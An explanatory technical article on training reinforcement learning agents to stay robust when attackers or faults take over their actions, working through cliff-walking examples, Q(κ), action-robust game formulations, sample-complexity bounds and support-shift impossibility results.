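# Training reinforcement learning agents to withstand attacks and malfunctions they have not yet met

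## The problem and the two approaches

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers hope to use it in power grids, traffic networks and other systems where a wrong action can do serious harm. An agent in such a system may lose control of its actions to an intruder or a broken component, and its designers want it to cope even with attacks and faults it has never encountered.

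Designers can prepare an agent in two ways. Before any trouble occurs, they can write down assumptions about who or what might take control of the agent, and how often, and compute a policy that allows for this. Or they can let the agent learn from attacks and failures that happen in training or in service. Designers can combine the two approaches, but each has a different weakness. The assumptions may be false, and experience of failure may be scarce or too damaging to gather on purpose.

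### Walking beside a cliff

A small textbook task illustrates most of the problem. In the version used in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019), an agent on a grid has to reach a goal square at the far end of a cliff. It loses one point for every move and 100 points for stepping over the edge, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge, and it is also the best path as long as the agent chooses every step itself.

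Now suppose that the brink is ten squares long, and that at each square an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the agent's move and always chooses the step over the edge. The agent then falls on about one attempt in ten, losing roughly ten points per attempt on average. A path one row further from the edge takes two extra moves, but an attacker needs two successive turns to push the agent off, so the detour is better. If the attacker's chance is only 1 in 1,000, the expected loss on the brink shrinks to about one point, and the detour loses more points than it saves. The two paths break even near a chance of 1 in 500. The best path therefore depends on the attacker's chance of choosing a move, which the grid does not show.

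In formal terms, the square the agent stands on is its state, the move is its action, and the number it receives after moving (−1 or −100) is the reward. The agent's rule for acting is its policy, which Bloembergen defines in *Reinforcement Learning for Critical Domains* as a mapping from states to the probabilities of actions. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

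The agent's goal is the most reward over the whole walk. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this quantity, the return, as the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. In the cliff experiments γ is 1, so a fall weighs the same whenever it comes.

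Most of the methods that follow work through a Q-function, written Q(s, a): the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Once the estimates are accurate, acting well is easy, because the agent only has to take the action with the highest value. It learns them by the temporal-difference update. After each move the agent compares its old estimate with a fresh one, made up of the reward it has just received and the value of the state in which it has arrived, and shifts the old estimate part of the way towards the new:

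Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and α is the step size. The fresh estimate is called the target, and the difference in brackets is called the temporal-difference error. The version with the maximum is called Q-learning.

Suppose the agent has never stepped over the edge and wrongly values that step at −13, which is also the value of the best move from the start. It steps over, receives −100 and returns to the start. The target is −100 − 13 = −113, the error is −100, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate moves to −23. One fall may be enough to make the agent avoid that step, but the estimate takes far longer to become accurate. After ten falls, with everything else unchanged, it is about −78. An accurate estimate matters once the agent has to weigh a small chance of falling against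 the extra steps of a detour.

During training, an agent explores by sometimes taking actions other than the one it currently values most, because otherwise it would never discover better ones. In the most common scheme, it takes a random action a fixed fraction of the time, for example one step in ten. García and Fernández warn that random exploration can lead to states in which the agent, the learning system or something outside it is harmed.

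Exploration also resembles a mild loss of control, since the agent's action is chosen at random. Q-learning ignores this because its target assumes the agent will take the best action at the next state. Beside a cliff, it learns the path along the edge and keeps falling off while it explores. The related method SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones, and so learns a path further from the edge. The agent therefore learns some caution from its own random actions, but these are usually harmless even beside a cliff, whereas an attacker would choose the step over the edge.

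### What an attack or a fault can change

An intruder who sends commands to a power grid's switches, or a motor that sticks, changes the action carried out, so the system does something other than what the agent chose. A forged or broken sensor changes what the agent observes. For example, the agent may be at the edge of a cliff while its sensor places it a row higher, and a sound policy then picks a fatal step. A heavier load or a slippery floor changes how the environment responds, so even a correct action based on a correct reading has a different result.

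Control engineers have long treated these problems separately. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start from a standard diagram with separate arrows for the control input, the measurement and an unknown disturbance. They then assume that the agent measures the true state, which excludes false readings. But one kind of problem can be modelled as another. Morimoto and Doya treat an error in the model of the environment as a disturbance, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* likewise treats differences between training and test conditions as extra forces on the system. Loss of control can also be modelled as part of the environment. Klima and his co-authors note that one could do this by adding a marker of who is in control to the state, which doubles the number of states. They prefer to keep the attacker in the agent's own calculation, where the designer can see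 and set the assumption.

The main case here is an agent losing control of its actions. A takeover is a step at which something other than the agent's policy chooses the action, and a controller is whatever chooses it, whether policy, attacker or fault. *Learning robust policies when losing control* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) gives three causes of takeovers: an adversary such as a hacker, a natural disaster such as an earthquake, and a mechanical defect. In its model, exactly one controller acts at each step, and each controller's probability of acting may depend on the state. The designer specifies the possible controllers and their probabilities, which together are called the prior over controllers. The possible controllers might include an attacker who picks the worst action for the agent, a fault that picks actions at random, and an intruder with its own goal.

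Such an attacker can only choose among the agent's own actions. It can make the agent step off the cliff, but it cannot move the cliff. This restriction matters because the Q-function holds values for bad actions as well as good ones. An agent with accurate estimates can therefore work out the most damaging step at any square, even if nobody has ever forced it to take one.

### Four degrees of exposure

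Training methods differ in how much of an attack the agent experiences. At the low end, the attack enters only the agent's value calculation. The κ-operator changes the update so that the agent values each square it reaches partly by the best next move and partly by the worst, weighted by the assumed attack rate κ. Nobody pushes the agent during training, so it has to discover the cliff through its own exploration.

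In a simulated attack, an artificial attacker supplied by the designer actually takes steps or applies forces in the simulator during training. The agent experiences the consequences and updates its estimates accordingly. The designer decides the attacker's goal and what it can do, so the agent's experience still reflects the designer's assumptions about attacks.

A designer who has a simulator of genuine failures can make them happen more often in training than they would in service. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 steps in service, the simulator might produce it once in ten, and the learning rule then gives each failure a thousandth of its ordinary weight to keep the averages correct. This is called importance sampling. Ciosek and Whiteson applied a form of it to rare events in 2017. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018) say in *Towards learning to best respond when losing control*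 that Ciosek and Whiteson's agent has to observe the rare events, while their own can reason about them in advance. Sampling failures more often makes up for the shortage of examples, but only for the kinds of failure that the simulator includes.

The high end consists of recorded attacks on the system in service. Only these provide information about what attackers and faults really do, but the designer of a safety-critical system has good reason to keep them rare.

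Takeovers are hard to learn from partly because they are rare. If one happens every 10,000 steps, the agent must act 10,000 times, on average, to see a single example, and that example concerns one action in one state. In the cliff calculation above, valuing one bad step correctly took far more than ten falls. Failures can also be very damaging. The 2019 paper lists traffic and transport networks, communication networks, security systems and smart grids as systems in which the failure of a few nodes can set off knock-on effects that destabilise the whole. Learning from such a failure may require the accident that the designer wanted to prevent.

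Some failures also cannot be undone. In the cliff simulation, the agent returns to the start after every fall, but a real aircraft or power station cannot be reset this way. The agent may also be unable to learn from the event. Klima and his co-authors allow for the case in which learning during the attack is impossible, which Bloembergen's slides attribute to the attack having compromised the system. An intruder who controls the agent's actions may well have stopped its updates too.

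### Where the idea came from

Engineers worked on robustness before machine-learning researchers did. Robust control, developed in the last decades of the twentieth century, starts from a set of possible versions of the machine under control and looks for one controller that keeps all of them stable. One branch, H∞ ("H-infinity") control, limits how strongly even the worst disturbance can drive the system into error.

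Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, brought worst-case thinking into the new field. He objected that nearly all work there judged a policy by its average result, which can be treacherous. García and Fernández reproduce an example of his in which one policy earns 311 points on average (plus a term common to both policies) and may earn as little as 44, while another earns 310 every time. The average favours the first policy. Heger's minimax criterion, which ranks policies by their worst outcome, gives up one point of average reward to raise the floor by 266. His learning rule replaces the usual update with

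Q̂(s, a) ← min { Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) }

so that an estimate can fall but never rise. One bad experience marks an action down for good, yet the agent must have that experience first.

García and Fernández report that Gaskett tried Heger's worst-case criterion in a cliff world with chance disturbances in 2003 and found it extremely pessimistic. The grid illustrates a possible reason. If any step can go wrong, a fall is the worst case on every path, so the criterion no longer separates the path along the edge from the detour. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls the worst-case approach "typically too restrictive". Researchers are still looking for criteria that account for risk without considering only the worst outcome. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025) pursue one in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* for problems with no discounting and no fixed end.

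Morimoto and Doya built on the other tradition, H∞ control, and made the disturbance a learner. They published the work as a conference paper in 2000 and as a journal article, the version later authors usually cite, in 2005. In their method, an actor learns the best control input while a "disturber" learns the most harmful disturbance. A term in the reward penalizes the disturber for the force it uses. If the penalty is too small, the problem has no solution, so an engineer cannot demand unlimited robustness. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that the agent has to swing upright. After training with a 1 kg weight, the robust controller also succeeded with a 3 kg pendulum and thirty times the friction, while an ordinary learning controller failed. On the original pendulum, the ordinary controller needed fewer swings. These results come from one changed setting in one simulated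 task, but they show a trade-off between robustness and performance under the original conditions.

The actor learns while the disturber, a simulated attack, acts against it. In 2018 Richard Klima, Daan Bloembergen, Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls sought robustness without simulated attacks in two workshop papers. They replaced the permanent contest between actor and disturber with occasional changes of control, so that one controller acts at a time and each may have any aim. Their agent maximises its expected reward given the probability of each controller, rather than its reward in the worst case. It can therefore ignore a threat that is rare enough, and it avoids the pessimism that Gaskett found.

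The second of these papers, from October 2018, states most plainly that an agent can learn a robust policy from a prior belief about how components might be compromised, without observing such an event during training. Somebody must supply that belief. Klima and colleagues describe it as a robustness target that the system's designer chooses, arguing that in many real settings experts know what attacks or malfunctions to expect. The 2019 paper leaves room for the other approach, since its plans for future work include an agent that learns the attacker's aim from experience.

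## Proofs for agents that are given a model of the attack

In the 2019 model of Klima and colleagues, the designer's belief about who might take control affects only the value that the agent gives to the state it has just reached. The rest of temporal-difference learning is unchanged, so much of the existing convergence theory still applies.

### Averaging over controllers

The model starts from a set C of controllers. Each controller σ is a policy that takes action a in state s with probability σ(s, a), and the agent's own policy π belongs to the set. In state s, controller σ acts with probability p(σ|s). The value of the state is

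V(s) = Σ p(σ|s) Σ σ(s, a) Q(s, a)

where the outer sum runs over the controllers and the inner sum over the actions. The inner sum is the return that the agent can expect if σ chooses the next action.

Suppose a state offers three actions worth −10, −20 and −90. The agent chooses the action 94% of the time, a fault picks one at random 4% of the time, and an attacker picks the worst one the remaining 2%. The agent would get −10 from its own choice, −40 on average from the fault's and −90 from the attacker's. The state is therefore worth −9.4 − 1.6 − 1.8 = −12.8, while an ordinary Q-learning agent would value it at −10.

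The agent puts this V into the usual update in place of the maximum, so the target becomes r + γV(s′). It still learns the rewards and the layout of the grid by trial and error. But it needs C and p in advance, and Klima and colleagues assume it knows them at least approximately.

In October 2018, Klima and colleagues described control by a transition function, in which the next controller can depend on the present one, so an intruder who gains control can keep it. Their 2019 formula instead draws a controller at every step regardless of who had control before, with probabilities that may depend on the state. The learning rules built on it simplify this further by using the same probabilities in every state.

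### Q(κ) and its variants

The simplest prior has two controllers, the agent and an attacker who always takes the action with the lowest Q-value. The attacker acts with probability κ. When the agent acts greedily, the inner sum for its policy is just the highest Q-value in the state, and the inner sum for the attacker is the lowest. The general formula then reduces to

V(s) = (1 − κ) max Q(s, a) + κ min Q(s, a)

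Klima and colleagues call the resulting method Q(κ). With κ = 0 it is ordinary Q-learning.

Q(κ) needs only one Q-function because the attacker's goal is the exact opposite of the agent's, so ranking the actions from best to worst for the agent also ranks them from worst to best for the attacker. This assumes the attacker knows the agent's action values as well as the agent does. Klima and colleagues take the assumption from Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a plan and an attacker observes it before responding. A random fault is even easier to model because it has no preferences to work out.

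An intruder with his own goal is harder to model. He may want to steer the agent to a particular square for reasons that the agent's reward does not record. The agent's Q-function estimates how each action affects the agent's own reward, not which action brings the intruder nearer to his square. For such cases, Klima and colleagues proposed a separate Q-function for each controller. Because the intruder never acts in training, the agent has to learn his Q-function from its own moves. It corrects for the difference by multiplying each update by the importance weight σ(a|s)/π(a|s), the probability that the intruder would take the action divided by the probability that the agent takes it. If the intruder would choose an action with probability 0.8 and the agent chooses it with probability 0.1, the weight is 8. The correction cannot help with actions the agent never takes, because they produce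 no updates.

The proposal is incomplete as printed. Every controller's update uses the same reward and the same next-state value, so the weight changes how fast a Q-function learns but not the values it converges to. The Q-functions will differ only if the designer also gives the intruder a separate reward. The agent can then use the intruder's Q-function to predict his move and its own Q-function to estimate how much that move would harm it. But the designer then has to guess the intruder's goal as well as his attack rate. The learning rules that both papers test assume an attacker who minimises the agent's own value.

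Expected SARSA(κ) applies the same idea to a method that allows for the agent's exploration. It replaces the maximum by the average over the actions that the agent's policy might take:

V(s) = (1 − κ) Σ π(s, a) Q(s, a) + κ min Q(s, a)

The agent then allows both for its own random moves and for the attacker's deliberate ones.

In the two-agent version, one agent moves a robot up and down and the other moves it left and right. They share a reward and a Q-function over pairs of actions, and the attacker can seize only one of them at a time, each with probability κ/2. The 2019 formula is

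V(s) = (1 − κ) max max Q + (κ/2) min₁ max₂ Q + (κ/2) min₂ max₁ Q

where the subscripts show which agent's action each operation ranges over. The order of the minimum and the maximum matters here, as a small example shows.

| Value of the pair | Agent 2 stays | Agent 2 moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 stays | −30 | −10 |
| Agent 1 moves down | −20 | −100 |

The best pair of actions is for agent 1 to stay and agent 2 to move right, worth −10. Suppose an attacker takes control of agent 1 and moves it down. If agent 2 sees this in time, it stays put and the loss is 20, the figure given by the 2019 formula. If agent 2 still moves right, the loss is 100. The 2018 paper uses this figure because its formula holds the partner's action fixed. A footnote in the 2019 paper describes the attacker as all-knowing and moving last. If agent 2 guards against such an attacker, it stays, the attacker leaves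 agent 1 where it is, and the result is −30, which matches neither figure. A designer who applies the method to a real system therefore has to know whether the healthy component can react within the same step.

### A choice between two states

Suppose that an agent can move either to a risky state, whose best and worst actions are worth −10 and −100, or to a safe one, where they are worth −12 and −14. Both moves cost the same. Under Q(κ) the two states have the values

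V(risky) = −10(1 − κ) − 100κ = −10 − 90κ

V(safe) = −12(1 − κ) − 14κ = −12 − 2κ

| κ | Risky state | Safe state | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.00 | −12.00 | risky |
| 0.01 | −10.90 | −12.02 | risky |
| 0.10 | −19.00 | −12.20 | safe |

The values are equal when 88κ = 2, so the agent prefers the safe state once κ exceeds 2/88, about 0.023. The numerator is the value the agent loses by choosing the safe state when there is no attack. The denominator is the difference between the two states' spreads, 90 and 2, where a state's spread is the value of its best action minus that of its worst. Small attack rates can therefore change the decision when the spread is large, as it usually is in a critical system.

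The result depends on the fatal action's value of −100 as well as on κ. If the agent has tried that action only a few times, its estimate may still be −40. The threshold then rises to 2/28, about 0.071, and an agent with κ = 0.05 goes to the risky state even though accurate values favour the safe one. More practice corrects the estimate, unless training never reaches the states in which the damage appears. The next section covers this problem, called support shift.

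Expected SARSA also gains some caution from its own exploration. With the same numbers, if the agent explores on one step in ten by choosing between the two actions at random, it takes the bad action on one step in twenty, and the risky state is worth −14.5, compared with −12.1 for the safe one. This exploration protects the agent as much as an assumed attack rate of 0.05 would, but only because there are two actions. If there were ten actions and one was fatal, the same exploration would select the fatal one on only one step in a hundred.

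### Two convergence theorems

Klima and colleagues prove that if κ shrinks to zero during training, Q(κ) converges to the optimal Q-function of the ordinary problem, the one without attacks. The argument compares the agent's current table with that optimum. Call the largest error anywhere in the table D. The target of ordinary Q-learning is then wrong by at most γD on average. Moving a share κ of the weight from the best action to the worst adds at most

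γκ × (the largest spread in any state)

to this error. For a spread of 90 and γ = 0.9, the extra error is at most 8.1 points when κ is 0.1 and 0.081 points when κ is 0.001. As κ vanishes the extra term vanishes too, and the standard convergence theorem applies. For Expected SARSA(κ), exploration has to fade as well, slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every action.

This theorem is a consistency check, showing that the operator does no lasting harm to performance once the designer withdraws the assumption. But an agent whose κ decays to zero also loses its protection and ends up on the path along the cliff edge, as a Q-learner would.

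Robustness depends on the other theorem, in which κ stays constant. Its proof uses results from *Generalized Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1996), which presents a single model that covers ordinary decision problems and many variations on them. In that model, the designer can replace the maximum in the Q-learning target with another summary of the action values. Learning still converges to a unique solution if the summary is a non-expansion and γ is below 1.

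A summary is a non-expansion if it never magnifies differences. If two Q-tables differ by at most d in every entry, their maxima in any state also differ by at most d, because raising every entry by d raises the maximum by exactly d, and smaller changes cannot raise it further. The same holds for the minima. The summary in Q(κ) is a weighted average of the maximum and the minimum, so it can differ by at most (1 − κ)d + κd = d, which makes it a non-expansion for every κ between 0 and 1. Klima and colleagues cite a theorem about "any linear combination", but the step needs nonnegative weights that sum to at most one. Twice the maximum, for example, is a linear combination that would double the difference.

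Each full round of updates multiplies the next state's value by the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, two tables that start 100 points apart are at most 90 apart after one round and less than one point apart after 44. All starting tables therefore approach the same final one, the robust Q-function for that κ. Klima and colleagues call it optimal, and they state explicitly that the word means only the fixed point of the chosen operator. A different κ has a different fixed point, and the theorem applies to both.

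The convergence proof for Expected SARSA(κ) assumes a fixed rate of exploration, so the method converges to a solution that accounts for the agent's random moves. Klima and colleagues conjecture that the method might also converge when exploration gradually stops, but they do not prove it.

In the two-agent case, a minimum of maxima is also a non-expansion, so the proof extends to the 2019 formula provided that the agents communicate freely while they learn. It would not extend to the 2018 formula, because a change of 0.2 in one table entry can move that formula's summary by 80 points. If, in the table above, the value of both agents staying were −10.1 instead of −30, agent 2's best plan would still be to move right, and an attack on agent 1 would be worth −100. At −9.9, agent 2 would plan to stay, and the attack would be worth only −20.

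Both theorems also need step sizes that shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The first sum can be infinite only if the agent updates every pair of state and action infinitely often. Even training without attacks therefore involves accidents, because the agent must keep choosing to step off the cliff for the proofs to hold.

### The missing discount factor

The theorems do not cover the experiments with these methods, because Klima and colleagues set γ to 1 in all the experiments. The shrinking argument then fails. Two tables that start 100 points apart are only guaranteed to stay within 100 points of each other, and the equation may have many solutions. For example, if every action in a state gives zero reward and leads back to the same state, the equation becomes V = V, which any value satisfies.

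The cliff world is easier to analyse, because the agent loses a point with every move and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. Even with an attack on one step in ten, an agent that takes the 13-move path along the edge completes it without interruption about once in four attempts (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). It will therefore reach the goal eventually, whereas an agent that wandered for ever would lose an unlimited number of points. Theorists have used conditions like these to handle games without discounting, calling a pair of strategies proper if play is certain to end. Such an argument would probably cover the cliff experiments for any κ below 1, but Klima and colleagues do not give it.

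The experiments also keep the step size constant (0.1 in the tests with different attack rates), whereas the theorems require it to shrink. This mismatch matters less in a deterministic grid, which has no noise for shrinking steps to average out.

### The attack as a game

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019), from the same month, reaches the formula in Q(κ) a second way. It treats loss of control as a game between the agent and an adversary. At each step, the agent's action is carried out with probability 1 − κ and the adversary's with probability κ. The adversary chooses a whole policy to make the agent's total discounted reward as low as possible, and the agent looks for the policy that does best against the worst such adversary.

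Games of this sort usually require each player to think about the other's move. Here the problem splits in two. Only one player's action takes effect at a step, so the expected reward is (1 − κ) times the reward for the agent's action plus κ times the reward for the adversary's, and the chances of reaching each next state divide in the same way. The agent's choice has no influence on what the adversary's step is worth. The best the agent can do is maximise its own part while the adversary minimises his, which gives

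V(s) = (1 − κ) max Q(s, a) + κ min Q(s, b)

with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), where P(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. This is the fixed point of Q(κ). The agreement adds something to the earlier result, because Klima and colleagues define their attacker by what he does at a single step. The game shows that an attacker who always takes the lowest-valued action is also the most harmful one in the long run.

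The agent therefore has a deterministic optimal policy, with one fixed action for each state. In many other games the best strategy is random. A player of rock, paper, scissors who always shows the same hand, for example, loses to anyone who notices. But an agent that may lose control gains nothing from being unpredictable, because the adversary replaces the agent's action and never has to counter it.

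Tessler and colleagues compare this with a noisy-action problem in which the system blends the agent's action a with the adversary's action b and carries out (1 − κ)a + κb. They show that the agent may now need a random policy. Suppose each side can push a lever with a force between −1 and 1, κ is one half, and the reward is the distance of the average force from zero. If the agent's push is fixed, the adversary can push equally hard the other way and reduce the reward to 0. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to push fully left or fully right, the average reward is one half, whatever the adversary does. The blended version resembles a steady force on a robot's arm, and Tessler and colleagues relate it to a robot that is heavier or lighter than its designers assumed. They compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push.

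### One number in place of a set of models

The probabilistic problem is also an instance of an older one, the robust Markov decision process, in which the designer specifies a set of possible environments, called the uncertainty set, and judges a policy by its result in the worst of them. It is often unclear how to choose this set. Tessler and colleagues show that κ defines one implicitly. The set contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − κ to the true environment and weight κ to the true environment as it would behave if some other policy chose the actions.

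On the cliff path, this set includes worlds where a step along the edge sometimes makes the agent fall, move back or move up, because the agent has actions with those results. It doesn't include worlds where a gust carries the agent two squares, because no action does that. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The designer only has to supply one number, or one for each state, but gets no protection from disturbances outside the resulting set.

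The equivalence also requires that the altered rewards and the altered movements come from the same substitute action. An adversary who could choose them separately might combine one action's penalty with another's destination, which would be a stronger attack than any takeover. The formula in the paper lists two separate sets, so applying it literally could produce too pessimistic a policy.

When the environment is known, the split makes the robust policy easier to compute. Tessler and colleagues alternate between finding the agent's best policy against the current adversary, using any standard solver, and using the resulting values to choose the adversary's most harmful action in each state. Updating the adversary this way only requires finding a minimum, whereas a general two-player game would require solving a small game in every state. The distance to the solution shrinks by a factor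 γ in each round.

Tessler and colleagues also analyse a slower version in which the adversary moves only a fraction η of the way to the new policy each round, and the factor multiplying the error becomes 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.9, reducing the error to one hundredth takes 44 rounds at full steps and 459 with η = 0.1. They expect the slower version to cope better with errors in the calculation, but leave the analysis of those errors to later work. The guarantee no longer applies when neural networks replace exact values, as in their robot experiments, and they call the method a heuristic in that case.

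### Two older relatives

Gaskett, who had shown in a cliff world how extreme the worst-case criterion was, had already combined optimism and pessimism in one target with a method called β-pessimistic Q-learning. Klima and colleagues describe Q(κ) as comparable to that method, and claim novelty for the more general operator, of which Q(κ) is one example. In their version, the weight is the probability of losing control at a step, which a security engineer can discuss, and the controller that takes over need not be the worst one. Setting κ = 1 is harsher than Heger's worst-case rule, because it assumes that the agent will never choose an action again. Heger's rule values each action by its worst outcome but still lets the agent choose.

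Minimax-Q is the other related learning rule. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) introduced it for games between two agents with directly opposed goals, and demonstrated it on a game in which the optimal policy is probabilistic. Both players act at every step, so the learner needs a value for every pair of actions. With four actions on each side, that is sixteen entries per state, whereas Q(κ) uses four. Klima and colleagues concede that losing control could be described as such a game, but argue that a general game-playing method would not take advantage of the fact that the attacker has the same actions as the agent.

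### How much training is enough

A convergence theorem describes what happens if training goes on for ever. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, worked out how many episodes suffice. They adopt the problem of Tessler and colleagues but give every episode a fixed length of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. The values then follow from working backwards:

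V_h(s) = (1 − κ) max Q_h(s, a) + κ min Q_h(s, b)

where h is the number of the step, Q_h adds the reward at step h to the expected value at step h + 1, and the value after the last step is zero. The calculation ends after H rounds, so it needs no shrinking argument and covers the case γ = 1.

Their learner is called ARRLC, for Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic value estimate for every action and narrows the gap between them as it gathers experience. At each step, it takes the action with the highest optimistic value with probability 1 − κ. With probability κ, it simulates an attack by taking the action with the lowest pessimistic value. ARRLC thus carries out simulated attacks during training, while Q(κ) only includes them in its calculations. The simulated attacks lead the learner to the states where real ones would leave it,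 so it can learn how to recover.

The certificate is the pair of estimates for the starting state. With high probability, the policy's true value under the assumed attack and the value of the best possible policy both lie between these estimates. If the estimates are 61 and 64, the policy falls at most 3 points short of the best. The learner returns the policy with the smallest gap between its estimates.

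For S states and A actions, ARRLC finds a policy within ε of the optimum after a number of episodes of the order of

SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε

up to logarithmic factors. The left-hand term is the larger one when ε is below 1/S, a stricter condition than the H/S that Liu and colleagues print. Earlier research had shown that no learner can guarantee better than SAH³/ε² on ordinary problems without attacks, so at that accuracy preparing for takeovers adds nothing to the order of the cost. Liu and colleagues obtain their lower limit by setting κ to 0, which turns the robust problem into the ordinary one. Their result is therefore the best possible for a method that must work at every κ, but problems with a particular positive κ could still be easier.

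The formula is more useful for comparisons than for planning. In a cliff world with 48 squares, four actions and 100 steps per episode, a permitted error of one reward unit makes the left-hand term 192 million and the right-hand term about 9.2 billion, before constants and logarithms. Halving the permitted error quadruples the left-hand term and doubles the right-hand term, while doubling the episode length multiplies both by eight. General methods for two-player games can solve the same problem, but Liu and colleagues report that these methods exceed the lower limit by a factor of A or H². Their own simpler variant, which stores no model of the environment, also exceeds it by a factor of H², which is 10,000 in this example.

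Liu and colleagues tested ARRLC on the cliff and on a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They trained it with κ = 0.2, then replaced some of its actions with either random actions or one fixed harmful action, which was a step down in the cliff world and a 0.5-newton push to the left on the cart. ARRLC earned much more reward overall than a similar learner that did not account for attacks, and it learned faster than the method of Klima and colleagues. The experiment is a fairly weak test of the guarantee because both test attackers are simpler than the one ARRLC was trained to withstand.

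Research on sample sizes has since advanced for related problems, where the environment's transition probabilities are uncertain rather than the agent's control of its actions. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Wang, 2025) studies systems that run indefinitely and are judged by average reward, where discounting is again unavailable. It assumes instead that the normal system is uniformly ergodic, which means that the influence of its starting state fades at a steady rate whatever the policy. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the time this fading takes. A power station that cannot recover from some failures would violate the assumption.

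*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) measures the distance between possible environments and the normal one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the permitted distance is below both (1 − γ)² and the smallest transition probability, learning a robust policy takes no more samples, in order of magnitude, than learning an ordinary one. With γ = 0.99, that limit is at most 0.0001. Once the distance reaches the logarithm of one over the smallest transition probability, only the worst possible path counts, much as in Heger's criterion. A set of this kind can make rare accidents common, but it leaves out any transition that never happens in the normal environment.

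### What the guarantee covers

In the action-robust theorems, the robust value for κ = 0.1 is a lower bound on the agent's expected return for every takeover rate up to 0.1 and whatever the attacker's aim, as long as the other assumptions hold. The bound covers lower rates because an attacker who takes over on 10% of steps can imitate one who takes over on 2% by choosing the agent's own action on the extra steps. It covers other aims because a fault, or an intruder with some other goal, can do no more harm than an attacker whose only aim is harm.

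The policy may not be the best one against these milder threats. In the two-state example, an agent with κ = 0.1 chooses the safe state and expects −12.2 at worst. If the only real danger is a fault that picks between the two actions at random on 2% of steps, the safe state earns −12.02 and the risky one would have earned −10.9. The agent still does better than its guaranteed minimum, but it earns about 1.1 less than it could have because it guards against a stronger threat than it faces.

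If takeovers happen more often than κ, the floor is wrong. An agent that assumes κ = 0.01 is correct, given that rate, to prefer the risky state, where it expects −10.9, but it gets −19 if the true rate is 0.1. The floor can also fail at the right rate if takeovers last more than one step. When the agent is one row away from the cliff edge, an attacker must control two consecutive steps to push it over. If takeovers are independent and κ = 0.01, the chance of this at any given point is 1 in 10,000. If an intruder keeps control after the first takeover, the chance is 1 in 100.

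In each of these cases the algorithm has converged correctly and the policy is optimal for the attack in the prior. More training would not correct the prior. Q(κ) treats κ as a constant and trains without attacks, so it has no data from which to estimate κ. ARRLC trains on many attacks, but its simulator produces them at the rate the designer entered, so even millions of episodes contain no information about the true rate.

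## Proofs of what cannot be learned without visiting the failure states

The cliff-walking agent can learn the penalty for falling because it can step over the edge while exploring. In other environments, an agent may never encounter failures during training, however long it explores. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, call this problem support shift, in which the worst environment the agent must withstand leads to states that it never, or almost never, reaches in training. They prove that no learning method can overcome this problem without further assumptions.

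### Two models that look the same in training

Lu and colleagues study a robust Markov decision process with episodes of H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent practises in one training environment. The uncertainty set around it is based on the total-variation distance between two probability distributions p and q,

½ Σ |p(s′) − q(s′)|

which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A set of radius ρ contains every environment in which each action's distribution over next states lies within ρ of the distribution in training. Suppose an action leads to state X 70% of the time and to Y 30% of the time. A radius of 0.1 then allows 60% and 40%. It also allows 60% and 30%, with the remaining 10% going to a state Z that the action never reaches in training. Earlier work on such sets had excluded this last case by definition.

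The proof uses a world with two states, a good one that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad one that gives none. Each episode starts in the good state and lasts three steps. In training, both of the agent's actions keep it in the good state. In the bad state, one action is more likely than the other to lead back to the good state, say with probability 0.9 rather than 0.2. Lu and colleagues consider two models of this world that differ only in which action has the higher probability.

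With ρ = 0.1, the worst environment drops the agent from the good state into the bad one on 10% of steps, and it lowers each chance of returning by 0.1. An agent that knows the better action can expect

1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79

points per episode, where 1.9 and 0.8 are the values of the good and bad states at the second step. With the other action, the 0.8 becomes 0.1 and the total is 2.72.

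| Action chosen in the bad state | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 2.79 | 2.72 |
| Action 1 | 2.72 | 2.79 |

The agent cannot learn from training which column applies. It stays in the good state and collects 3 points in every episode, whichever model is true and whatever it tries, so its choice for the bad state is a guess. In at least one of the two models, guessing loses the agent an average of at least 0.035 points per episode.

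Lu and colleagues define regret as the sum of these losses over K episodes. It measures how much worse the agent's policies would do than the best policy if the worst environment arrived, not the points the agent loses in training. In ordinary problems, a good learner's regret grows with √K, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Here the regret is at least 35 points after 1,000 episodes and 35,000 after a million. Lu and colleagues extend the example to longer episodes and obtain a regret of order ρHK for any algorithm.

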